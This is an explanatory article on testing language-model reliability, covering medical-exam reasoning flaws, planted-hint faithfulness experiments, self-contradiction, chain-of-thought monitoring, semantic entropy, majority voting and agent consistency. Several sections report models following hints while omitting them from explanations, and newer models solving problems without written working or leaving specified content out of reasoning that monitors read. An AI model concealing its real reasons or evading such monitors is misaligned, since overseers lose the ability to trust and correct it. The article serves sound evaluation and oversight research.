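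The follow-up test needs to score each behaviour separately. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports drift in a Claude 4.6 model under a model name that Anthropic describes as fixed. One component of the bias had halved while a related component stayed the same, so a single summary score could have hidden the change.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports a similar result for two small open models trained on harmful medical advice. The models became more self-interested, but an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change. One of the two models could reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers showed almost no effect until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, they became steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A customer who sometimes turns reasoning off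 to save money should therefore test both settings.

Kaplan also recommends first comparing the unchanged model with itself, to learn how large a difference noise produces, and stating how large a change the test could have missed. A customer who finds no significant fall in scores can keep using the service, but should take a new baseline for the monitor and look for new border inputs, because the old ones may no longer be near-ties. If the scores have fallen, the customer can send the provider the date and the paired answers, and move to another version or provider while waiting for a reply.

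## Right answers with wrong or missing reasons: medical questions and planted hints

A monitor that compares a service on two dates can't find a fault present on both, such as a wrong return limit that a shop's assistant has applied since launch. Finding such a fault means checking the reasons behind the answers. Much of the research on this uses medical exam questions, because they have an answer key and because a bad reason behind a correct diagnosis could harm the next patient.

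### GPT-4 and the medical image quiz

The *New England Journal of Medicine* runs a quiz called the Image Challenge, in which readers look at a medical image and choose one of five answers. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (2024), Jin, Chen and colleagues gave 207 of these questions to GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could read images. They prompted it to describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge, and reason step by step to an answer, in separate sections. Nine physicians answered the questions in their own specialties without looking anything up. They then read the journal's explanations and marked each section of GPT-4V's replies as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

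GPT-4V got 169 of the 207 questions right (81.6%) and the physicians 161 (77.8%), a difference that chance could easily produce. But 60 of GPT-4V's 169 correct answers (35.5%) had a flaw in at least one section. The image description was flawed in 46, the reasoning in 21 and the medical knowledge in 15. The other 109 correct answers, 53% of all 207 replies, had no flaw that the reviewer noticed.

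In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis and gave several pieces of evidence, but one step in its reasoning was wrong because it failed to recognise that the two skin lesions in the picture, shown from different angles, had the same cause. In another, it chose the right answer to a question about the eye, but its reasoning lacked a necessary step, a sound reason for ruling out a condition with a similar sign and a very different cause.

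The 35.5% figure depends on who did the marking, because only one physician marked each question in the main analysis. When others re-marked the 34 general internal medicine questions, agreement was moderate on the image descriptions (kappa 0.47) and higher on the reasoning (kappa 0.70). The true share may be higher than 35.5%, because physicians who answered more questions correctly also tended to find more flaws. Nobody marked the physicians' own reasons, so the figure can't be compared with a human rate.

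Jin and colleagues also could not tell whether the flaws had affected the answers. A model may describe an image badly and still choose correctly because the text of the question contains enough information. Finding out requires changing the question.

### Taking away the right answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a benchmark in the style of the American medical licensing exam, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was the right choice in 68 of them. The researchers argued that a model that had worked through the case should notice that none of the remaining diagnoses or treatments fitted.

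| Model | Correct on the 68 original questions | Correct after the change |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 | 29 |

Three other models lost between 18 and 25 questions each. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length, lost the fewest. The paper reports that all of these drops are statistically significant, but DeepSeek-R1's is borderline. By an exact test, its net loss of six questions is significant only if no question went from wrong to right.

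The changed questions may simply be harder. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reprints a MedQA question about a baby boy with repeated infections, light skin, silver hair and large bubbles full of microbes in his white blood cells. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, and a student who half remembers the disease can pick it as the best of the five options. If "None of the other answers" replaces it, the student must rule out four other immune disorders, which requires firmer knowledge but not a different way of reasoning. Bedi and colleagues' results show that the original scores overstated the models' ability. But they report no human score on the changed questions, so their results don't show how much of the drop was due to bad reasoning.

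Newer models handle such changes better, up to a point. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on pairs of logic problems with the same meaning but different wording. At medium and high reasoning effort, its scores stayed nearly perfect up to a problem length of 1,024. At 2,048 and high effort, it got 94% right in the original wording but only 65% in the equivalent one. The presentation also changed at that length, so length may not be the only cause. Testing only the original wording would have shown few errors.

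### The planted-hint experiment

An answer can also depend on something that the explanation never mentions. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) traces the usual test for this to a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues. ("Chain of thought" is the common name for a model's written reasoning, and researchers call it *faithful* if it reflects how the model actually reached the answer.) The test has four steps:

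1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint towards a different option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many explanations in those cases mention the hint.

If h is the hinted option, y the answer without the hint, and y_h and z_h the answer and reasoning with it, the acknowledgement rate is

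$$a=\frac{\text{number of cases with } y\neq h,\ y_h=h \text{ and } z_h \text{ mentioning the hint}}{\text{number of cases with } y\neq h \text{ and } y_h=h}$$

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the early results. Turpin and colleagues found that cues such as suggested answers swayed models on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations gave other reasons. In 2025 Anthropic repeated the experiment on models trained to reason, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases in which it had followed one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Explanations that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it. Anthropic also trained models in a setting where using the hints earned a reward. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

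Young ran the same six kinds of hint on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, or about 29% of the answers given with a hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model family and training method than on size.

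Keywords referring to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young concludes that the models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, a customer whose provider hides the reasoning sees only the final answer, which is less likely to mention the hint.

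Afolabi and colleagues tested commercial models on 100 medical questions from MedQA, with a hint at the end stating that a certain option was correct. The table shows the results when the hint was wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 27% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 17% | 80% | 51% |
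| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 15% | 85% | Almost never |

Companies train these models to follow instructions, and a model may reasonably treat a planted hint as information from somebody who knows the answer. Following the hint is less worrying than then presenting a medical argument for the wrong diagnosis. Claude was more open than the other models but followed the wrong hint about as often. An older trick, making B the correct option in all three worked examples before the question, no longer had much effect, and the models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases.

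A model may switch to the hinted option even when the hint didn't influence it. Suppose a model answers A on 90% of runs and B on 10% without a hint. If a tester asks once plainly and once with a hint towards B, and the model ignores the hint, its answers will still go from A to B 9% of the time. The model is right to leave the hint out of its explanation, but the test counts this as an omission. Testers could identify most of these cases as output variance by first asking the plain question several times.

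### Does leaving out a hint make an explanation false?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that the planted-hint test mistakes incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A few sentences can't describe everything that happens inside a model, so an explanation may leave out the hint and still describe part of the real process.

They repeated the experiment on three small models, and by the usual rule at least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful. They then replaced each of those explanations with three dots and let the model answer again. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. Where the answer changed, the written steps had contributed to it even though they didn't mention the hint. In the remaining cases, which were the majority in most settings, the model gave the same answer without the written steps.

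Zaman and Srivastava also drew 128 explanations for each question and looked at the n runs that had followed the hint. If c of these mention it, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen explanations does so is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4b and below 0.5 for the other two models. Drawing more explanations hardly helped when the hint was in hidden data or in a pattern of black squares. The Gemma result shows that the model can mention the hint, but a single explanation may still be unlikely to mention it. If each explanation has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is already about 0.9.

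Their argument is strongest as a warning against using the acknowledgement rate to measure how many explanations are worthless. It does not justify basing a decision on an explanation that leaves out the hint. A doctor who reads four sound reasons for option B needs to know that the model would have chosen C without the professor's remark.

### Contradictory answers without any hint

Few real prompts contain a line giving away the answer, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for the same fault in ordinary questions (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, 2025). They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions in which the second reverses the first, so one answer must be yes and the other no.

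When asked whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash said no in 198 of 200 runs. This is correct, because the river is in India and the Salar is a salt flat in Argentina. In one run, the model explained that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. By the same reasoning, the salt flat is south of the river, but when asked whether it was, the model said no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those, it claimed that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each explanation might seem acceptable on its own, but the first relies on a comparison that the second rejects.

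Each model answered every question ten times. Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair of questions only if the model's accuracy on them differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors leaned the same way as its answers across that whole group of questions. This rules out most, but not all, pairs that differ by chance. For the eight models with the lowest rates, they collected many more responses and confirmed 76% of the flagged pairs on average.

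GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs. DeepSeek-R1 was at 0.37%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.14%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget at 0.04%, which is two pairs. Claude did slightly worse with a much larger budget, because on some questions it made up reasons for an answer when it had previously said it lacked the information.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also the model that did not mention three quarters of the hints in Anthropic's experiment. The two results are compatible, because the hint experiment measures how often the model fails to mention a known influence, while the other result measures how often a strong leaning towards yes or no leads it to contradict itself. But together they show that a hint experiment is little guide to how often explanations are misleading in everyday use.

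Arcuschin and colleagues believe that the models often lean towards an answer first and then find reasons for it. They found traces of this leaning in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began. They also accept that a different wording could lead a model to recall different facts. A model that gives one release date for a film in the first question and another in the second may have based each answer on the date it recalled. The contradiction reveals a fault whether the cause is a prior leaning or faulty recall, but looking up the date would fix only the faulty recall.

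### A wrong step and an omitted basis

GPT-4V's misreading of the photograph is a *wrong step*, and so is the 60-day limit when the shop's assistant applies it to an opened lamp. A reader who knows the subject can find both errors in the text. A hint that decided the answer but goes unmentioned is an *omitted basis*, and the text can leave it out without containing any errors.

Suppose a customer who wants to return a lamp mentions having 50,000 followers online. The assistant offers cash and explains that cash is the simplest refund for a single item. Shop policy allows cash, so the reply needs no correction. But if the tester removes the mention of followers and the share of cash offers falls from 60% to 40%, the followers were part of the reason for offering cash. Detecting that difference takes about 94 runs of each version, as in the example of the misrouted requests.

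Both faults are reasoning failures, because an explanation that omits the deciding factor lacks a necessary step. Stating the rule clearly or putting it in ordinary code fixes the wrong limit. The simplest fix for the influence of followers is to keep follower information out of the input, because the model would still favour popular customers even if it disclosed this in its explanation.

### Reading the steps

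Experts are the natural choice to check for wrong steps, but their time is expensive, and Jin and colleagues found that they disagree. Lay readers are a poor substitute. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten lay people rate models' replies to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians rated some models clearly higher than others, while the lay people rated them all about equally.

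*Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* lists faults found in answers to medical questions, and reviewers should agree on a written list like this before they start. One fault is anchoring, which means sticking to early information despite later evidence. In the paper's example, a patient with known epilepsy collapses and the heart trace shows a complete heart block, but the model still attributes the collapse to a seizure.

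A language model can grade the steps of a solution. *ProcessBench* (2024) tested this on 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems in which people had marked the first wrong step, if there was one. Among the solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing a wrong step rose from 3.5% in the easiest of four sets to 51.8% in the hardest. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of correct steps when the problem is difficult. Grading was also weakest on difficult problems. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), models trained specifically to grade steps did poorly on problems harder than those they had learned from, often worse than general models simply asked to criticise the solution. Among the general models, o1-mini, which was trained to reason, did better than GPT-4o.

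Those graders are now old, but later studies also show that a grader's reliability depends on its task. Arcuschin and colleagues' grader only had to decide whether a piece of reasoning supported yes or no, and a second, stronger grader agreed with it on 99.3% of responses. Deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint's influence is harder. Zaman and Srivastava's grader matched the labels the researchers assigned themselves 80% of the time. Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that invited the model to please the user, agreement between methods fell to a kappa of 0.06, hardly better than chance. A ten-point gap between two hint studies may therefore come entirely from the graders.

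Even a good grader raises many false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose it catches 80% of faulty explanations and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If 20% of explanations are faulty, two thirds of its flags are correct. If only 2% are faulty, about six in seven flags are wrong, and an expert has to separate them from the correct ones.

Arcuschin and colleagues describe hard mathematics problems in which a model reached a correct conclusion through an illogical step and presented it as proved. When they showed the same model that step in a separate conversation, it classified the step as illogical. Having the model assess its steps in a new conversation is therefore an easy first check, though it can't find errors that the model repeats in its assessment.

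Recomputation does not rely on the grader's judgement. A short program would have caught GPT-4's claim that 4,323 leaves a remainder when divided by 3. Young describes Faithful CoT, in which the model translates the question into a program and the computer runs it to get the answer, so the written steps are the ones that produced the answer. In the shop, the model would only fill in the number of days and whether the box had been opened, and ten lines of code would apply the limits. Similarly, a proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules.

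These tools can't check whether the model translated the problem correctly. If the model records the opened lamp as unopened, the code will apply the 60-day limit correctly and still accept a late return. Similarly, a proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The tools also work only on questions that someone can write as a program, which excludes most medical judgement.

### Changing the input or the reasoning

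To find something that influenced a model's decision but is missing from its reasoning, a tester has to suspect it and then vary it. Natural candidates are the customer's name, the order of the options and the opinion of the person asking. Recent work by Arcuschin and colleagues, mentioned in the 2026 paper on preference cues, automates the search for such influences in the input.

A tester can also check whether the answer depends on the facts cited in the explanation. Afolabi and colleagues had each model quote the facts its steps relied on, then blacked out those facts in the question one at a time and asked again. The answer changed only about one time in ten. They take this as a sign that many of the stated reasons were not the real ones.

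That conclusion is too strong. In the case of the baby boy, a doctor who had used all the symptoms would still diagnose Chediak-Higashi syndrome without the mention of silver hair, because the white blood cells also indicate it. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one fact at a time misses cases where several facts support the same answer. They also compared the answer to each changed question with a single answer to the original, so some of the changes they saw may be ordinary variance.

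They also report that removing a fact corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right ones wrong. But ChatGPT-5 started with only eight wrong answers and 92 right ones, and its overall accuracy fell by two points. For the other two models, the difference between the rates could be due to chance.

Another method changes the reasoning instead of the question. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut explanations off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. If the model already gives its final answer after the first of eight sentences, the other seven probably did not produce it. If the answer keeps changing until the end, the steps are influencing it, although they may still be incomplete. According to Young's summary of the study, the influence of the written reasoning varied greatly between tasks. The method requires control over the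 reasoning text, which customers of most commercial models do not have.

### Why imperfect explanations can still help a monitor

AI companies also use written reasoning to monitor agents for misconduct, such as cheating on a test. The reasoning doesn't have to be a complete explanation for this to work, as long as a model that plans to cheat usually writes something that reveals the plan. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed but still recommend investing in the method alongside others.

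Hint experiments may make monitoring a model's written reasoning look less promising than it is. A model can copy a hinted answer without writing anything down, but a plan with many stages is harder to carry out without notes. One small result in Young's survey also suggests that models mention the influences a monitor would care about most. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

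OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that read a model's reasoning outperformed those that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that explanations were longer when they didn't mention the hint. More text gives a monitor more chances to find a clue, but a model that leaves out the real reason may also need more words to justify its answer some other way.

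### Answers without written working

The case for monitoring depends on models needing to write down their reasoning for difficult tasks, but this need is shrinking. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, found that models that predict text better after pre-training also reason better without written steps, and that some changes to network design also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what its reasoning shows. Wang and colleagues call these measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

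*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the same trend in tests of models before release. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. The limit was about 6 minutes for the earlier models AISI had tested. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often they do this in real use.

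For operators, this makes a bare answer weaker evidence that the model did no working than it was with older models. When the June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered a prime-number question with a bare "No", it had almost certainly not done the calculation, but a bare answer from GPT-6 Astra may rest on working that nobody can see. A model may also write out neat steps that it did not need. Reading the steps is still a good way to find errors in them, but tests that change the question matter more because they work whether or not the model writes anything down.

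Developers may be able to slow the trend. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for helping a reader predict the model's answer better than the question alone would. They tried it on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. The reward does not depend on whether the steps are valid. An assistant that always writes "the limit is 60 days" and then accepts the return of a lamp opened 45 days ago would score well, because its reasoning predicts its answer.

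## Errors that return on every run

Repeating a question measures output variance, but it is a much poorer guide to reasoning failure, because a faulty step can give the same answer every time. People may still trust an answer that ten runs agree on, and distrust one that they don't, because repetition requires neither an expert to check the model's steps nor somebody who suspects a particular fault and can change the question to test for it.

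### Grouping answers by meaning

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) first group answers by meaning so that rewordings don't count as variance.

1. Ask the model the same question ten times at temperature 1.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A second language model judges this.
3. Work out the share p of the ten answers that falls in each group c.
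4. Compute the entropy of these shares:

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

This version needs only the answers. Another version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, and performs about equally well.

One of the paper's examples is a question about the target of the drug sotorasib. The model sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose ten runs give G12C five times, G12D three times and some other protein twice. The three terms are 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32, so H is 1.03. If all ten runs give G12D, there is one group with a share of 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so H is 0, the same as if all ten answers had been correct.

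Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79, meaning that a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one 79% of the time. Entropy computed from the wording, without grouping answers by meaning, reached 0.69. Farquhar and colleagues claim success only for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, which they call confabulations. They say the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, whether from bad training data or a systematic failure of reasoning.

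The grouping can also go wrong. A model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered 1 October 1998 twice and just 1998 once. The method treated these as different answers and flagged a correct reply. An operator who needs only the year should tell the judging model so.

### Wrong answers that never vary

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors that this method leaves out. They took each model's answer at temperature 0 and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. If the first answer was wrong and all 16 meant the same thing, they counted it as a *self-consistent error*.

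In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied from run to run, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of a larger model's errors. If a small model makes 200 varying errors and 50 self-consistent ones, and a large model makes 50 of each, the share rises from a fifth to a half. After an operator upgrades to a better model, repeating a question may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

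The researchers then tried four kinds of error detector. The table gives the AUC of each for Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions.

| Detector | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's own verdict on its answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier reading the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |

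Semantic entropy fails here almost by definition. If every error in the set has an entropy near zero, no correct answer can score much lower, so the method can't do better than guessing. The results in the other rows are more informative. A model gives high probability to a wrong answer that it keeps repeating, and tends to approve that answer when asked whether it is correct. Even the classifier, which Tan and colleagues trained on labelled examples, lost accuracy.

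As with the 16-run test of financial tasks, there are too few samples to show that an error never varies, and a temperature of 0.5 hides some variety that would appear at the usual setting of 1. Some of these errors would therefore vary if the model were run more times. The cause of the rest is unclear, though the paper suggests common misconceptions in the training data.

More recent models have the problem too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 samples per question. In one set of results on the science questions, a model's agreement with itself was at least 0.8 in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. A smaller check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, found the same overconfidence.

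A self-consistent error may not be a reasoning failure, because a model can reason validly from a fact it has learned wrongly. A model can also give the same correct answer ten times through faulty reasoning, as when the shop's assistant reaches the right answer about an opened lamp after 24 days by wrongly applying the 60-day limit. Checking whether the steps are sound requires inspecting them and altering the questions, as described in the previous section.

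### Majority voting

Many systems run a model several times and keep the most common answer. For a yes-or-no question that the model gets right with probability p, the chance that at least three of five independent runs are right is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

If p is 0.7, the vote is right 84% of the time. If p is 0.4, it is right only 32% of the time, so voting has made things worse. More runs widen the gap: with 25, the two figures become 98% and 15%. Voting finds the model's favourite answer, and it helps exactly when that favourite is correct. (With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as the wrong votes are scattered.)

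An operator can't tell from an average score which case applies. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on three fifths of a test's questions and a 40% chance on the rest, for an average of 70%. Taking a majority vote over five answers raises the first group to 99% and lowers the second to 32%, for a total of 72%. An operator who put the average of 0.7 into the formula would have expected 84%, but the actual gain is two points at five times the cost.

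The operator can check whether majority voting improves accuracy by taking a sample of questions with known answers, running each one perhaps ten times, and comparing the accuracy of the majority answers with that of a single run. Without known answers, the operator can measure only the size of the majority.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians describe the same contrast by splitting error into two parts. Score a run 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and let p be the chance of a pass. The average squared distance from a perfect score is then 1 − p, and it splits as follows:

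$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

At p = 0.4, the error of 0.60 consists of 0.36 from bias and 0.24 from variance. Averaging the scores of five runs divides the variance by five, to about 0.05, but does not change the 0.36 from bias.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) confirmed with o4-mini that averaging over repeated answers reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. The researchers drew 320 answers to each graduate-level science question and averaged the model's probabilities over groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size.

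The researchers mainly wanted to know whether advanced AI will go wrong by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by acting erratically. They therefore measured what they call "error-incoherence", the share of error that comes from variance. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models multiple-choice questions and safety questionnaires, and gave some of the models programming tasks too. They usually ran each question at least 30 times.

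Variance made up more of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer. This could be because those questions were harder, but the pattern also held among attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had about the same accuracy as the shorter half, but variance made up a clearly larger share of their error. Raising the reasoning setting in the API had a much weaker effect, and for most models it reduced variance's share.

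The results for model size are mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, a smaller share of the larger models' errors varied between runs on easy questions. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and this measure as inconsistent. Tan's team counted errors of each kind on factual questions, while Hägele's team measured shares on reasoning tasks, so both sets of results can be true.

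The name of the measure drew the sharpest criticism. *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM on the forum LessWrong, points out that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent, while an excellent one whose few remaining errors are random would count as very incoherent. In the squared version above, variance divided by error for a single pass-or-fail task is p(1 − p)/(1 − p), which equals p, the pass rate. A model that improves from 40% to 90% therefore goes from 0.4 to 0.9 on the measure, even though its variance drops from 0.24 to 0.09. One of the researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise term, and the team revised its blog post.

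*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* questions the comparison of long and short attempts, because a long argument may justify more of the answer options than a short one, whichever model writes it. If so, the result reflects the questions rather than the models. This is a fair objection to a claim about causes. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that varying errors have at least three mechanisms, each with its own fix.

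None of this changes how averaging works, and an operator can use the correlation without knowing its cause. If long attempts vary more, it makes sense to repeat those first when there is money for only a few extra runs. Agents are an exception because their actions often can't be undone. The shop can take a vote across several runs on whether to pay a refund, but it has to do so before paying the refund.

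### Two ways to average 90%

Suppose two agents each have ten tasks. The first passes each task 90% of the time. The second always passes nine of them and always fails the tenth. Both average 90%, and one run per task isn't enough to tell them apart, as with the daily coding tracker.

Two measures can. If p_t is the chance of passing task t and there are T tasks, then

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac1T\sum_t\left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right]\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k=\frac1T\sum_t p_t^{\,k}$$

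The first is the chance that at least one of k runs passes, and the second is the chance that all of them do.

| | Average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task passes 90% of the time | 90% | nearly 100% | 43% |
| Nine always pass, one never does | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Which agent is preferable depends on how it is used. If a test can detect a failed run, as in programming, the first agent can try again and will almost always succeed. If the output of each run goes straight to a customer, the second is easier to manage, because staff can take over the one task it fails.

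*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn et al., 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents that issue refunds and change bookings. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, passed fewer than half of the benchmark's tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, examined whether later models had become more consistent as well as more accurate. The group includes Narayanan, who with Kapoor had criticised the prime-number test of GPT-4. They ran 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 τ-bench tasks. (They left out 24 other airline tasks from τ-bench because an earlier audit had found mistakes in them.) Their measure of *outcome consistency* is

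$$C=\frac1T\sum_t(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

where p̂_t is the share of the runs of task t that passed. A task that always passes or always fails scores 1, and one that passes half the time scores 0. With enough runs, the first agent above would score 0.64 and the second 1.

Accuracy rose substantially over 24 months of releases, but consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Temperature was 0 wherever the provider allowed it, so these figures may overstate the agents' consistency.

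An agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect consistency score of 1, so the score means little without the accuracy beside it. The score can also fall when a model improves, because a task that it used to fail on every run and now passes on half of them moves from 1 to 0. This may explain some of the slow progress in consistency. Using five runs also makes the scores a little too high, so an agent that passes at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

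At the same accuracy, one agent may fail on a fixed set of tasks that engineers can find and debug, while another fails on a different set each time. Rabanser and colleagues make this point in answering the objection that better models will become reliable anyway. They agree that a model that is always right is consistent, but current agents are far from that, and benchmarks get harder as models improve.

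### One problem with a hundred different numbers

A task that fails on every run shows a stable gap but not how wide it is. In *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson measure the gap by changing the numbers in a problem. Their benchmark, Turbulence, has 60 templates for short Python programs. One asks for a function that adds up the even numbers in a list from position p₁ to position p₂, inclusive. Each template has 100 versions with different values, and tests that adapt to those values check every program.

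Each model wrote five programs for every version, which gives three scores per template: the share of all programs that are correct, the share of versions with at least one correct program, and the share of versions with five correct programs. Suppose a model always solves 80 of the 100 versions, never solves 15, and solves the other 5 on three runs out of five. The scores are 83%, 85% and 80%. The 15 points between the second score and 100% are the stable gap, and the 5 points between the second and third scores are variance. If the model instead had an 83% chance of solving each version on every run, the second score would be almost 100% and the third about 39%.

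Honarvar and colleagues tested 22 models. The best were GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5. On a typical template, these four produced at least one correct program for 99% or more of the versions, but they did noticeably worse on between 8 and 13 of the 60 templates. Setting the temperature to 0 made correct programs more repeatable for some models but hardly changed how many programs were correct. All 22 models are now old, so the scores matter less than the method.

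The paper argues that a model that truly reasons should not solve a problem for most values and fail for a few. This is persuasive for ordinary values, such as positions 100 to 200, but weaker for edge cases, where a careful programmer might also make mistakes. For example, one prompt asks for all the elements between positions 0 and 1, both exclusive, so the correct answer is an empty list. Five failures in a row can also be bad luck, since a model with a 20% chance of solving a version of a question will fail all five runs about a third of the time. A faulty test can also make it look as if the model consistently fails on a particular value. When two experienced programmers tried out the templates before the experiment, their answers led to corrections in ten questions and ten sets of tests.

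The shop can apply the same idea without writing any code. The tester asks about an opened lamp that arrived 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90 days ago, five times for each age. If the assistant starts refusing after 60 days instead of 30, the errors at 40, 50 and 60 days are consistent, and the tester can tell from those ages which rule it is applying. Asking about 45 days fifty times would show only that the assistant accepts the return. If acceptances and refusals are mixed at every age, no single rule fits, and the tester should look for variance or for something else in the question that affects the answer.

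### Resampling or a different checker

Resampling is worthwhile when runs give different answers and either the most common answer is usually right or a simple test can pick out a good one. Differing answers can also indicate an unreliable answer, and Farquhar's team suggest that a system could then decline to answer, warn the user, or search for the facts. When the runs agree, running the same model again adds almost nothing, so if a mistake would be serious, the operator needs a check that is unlikely to make the same mistakes: a calculation, the text of the policy, a person, or another model.

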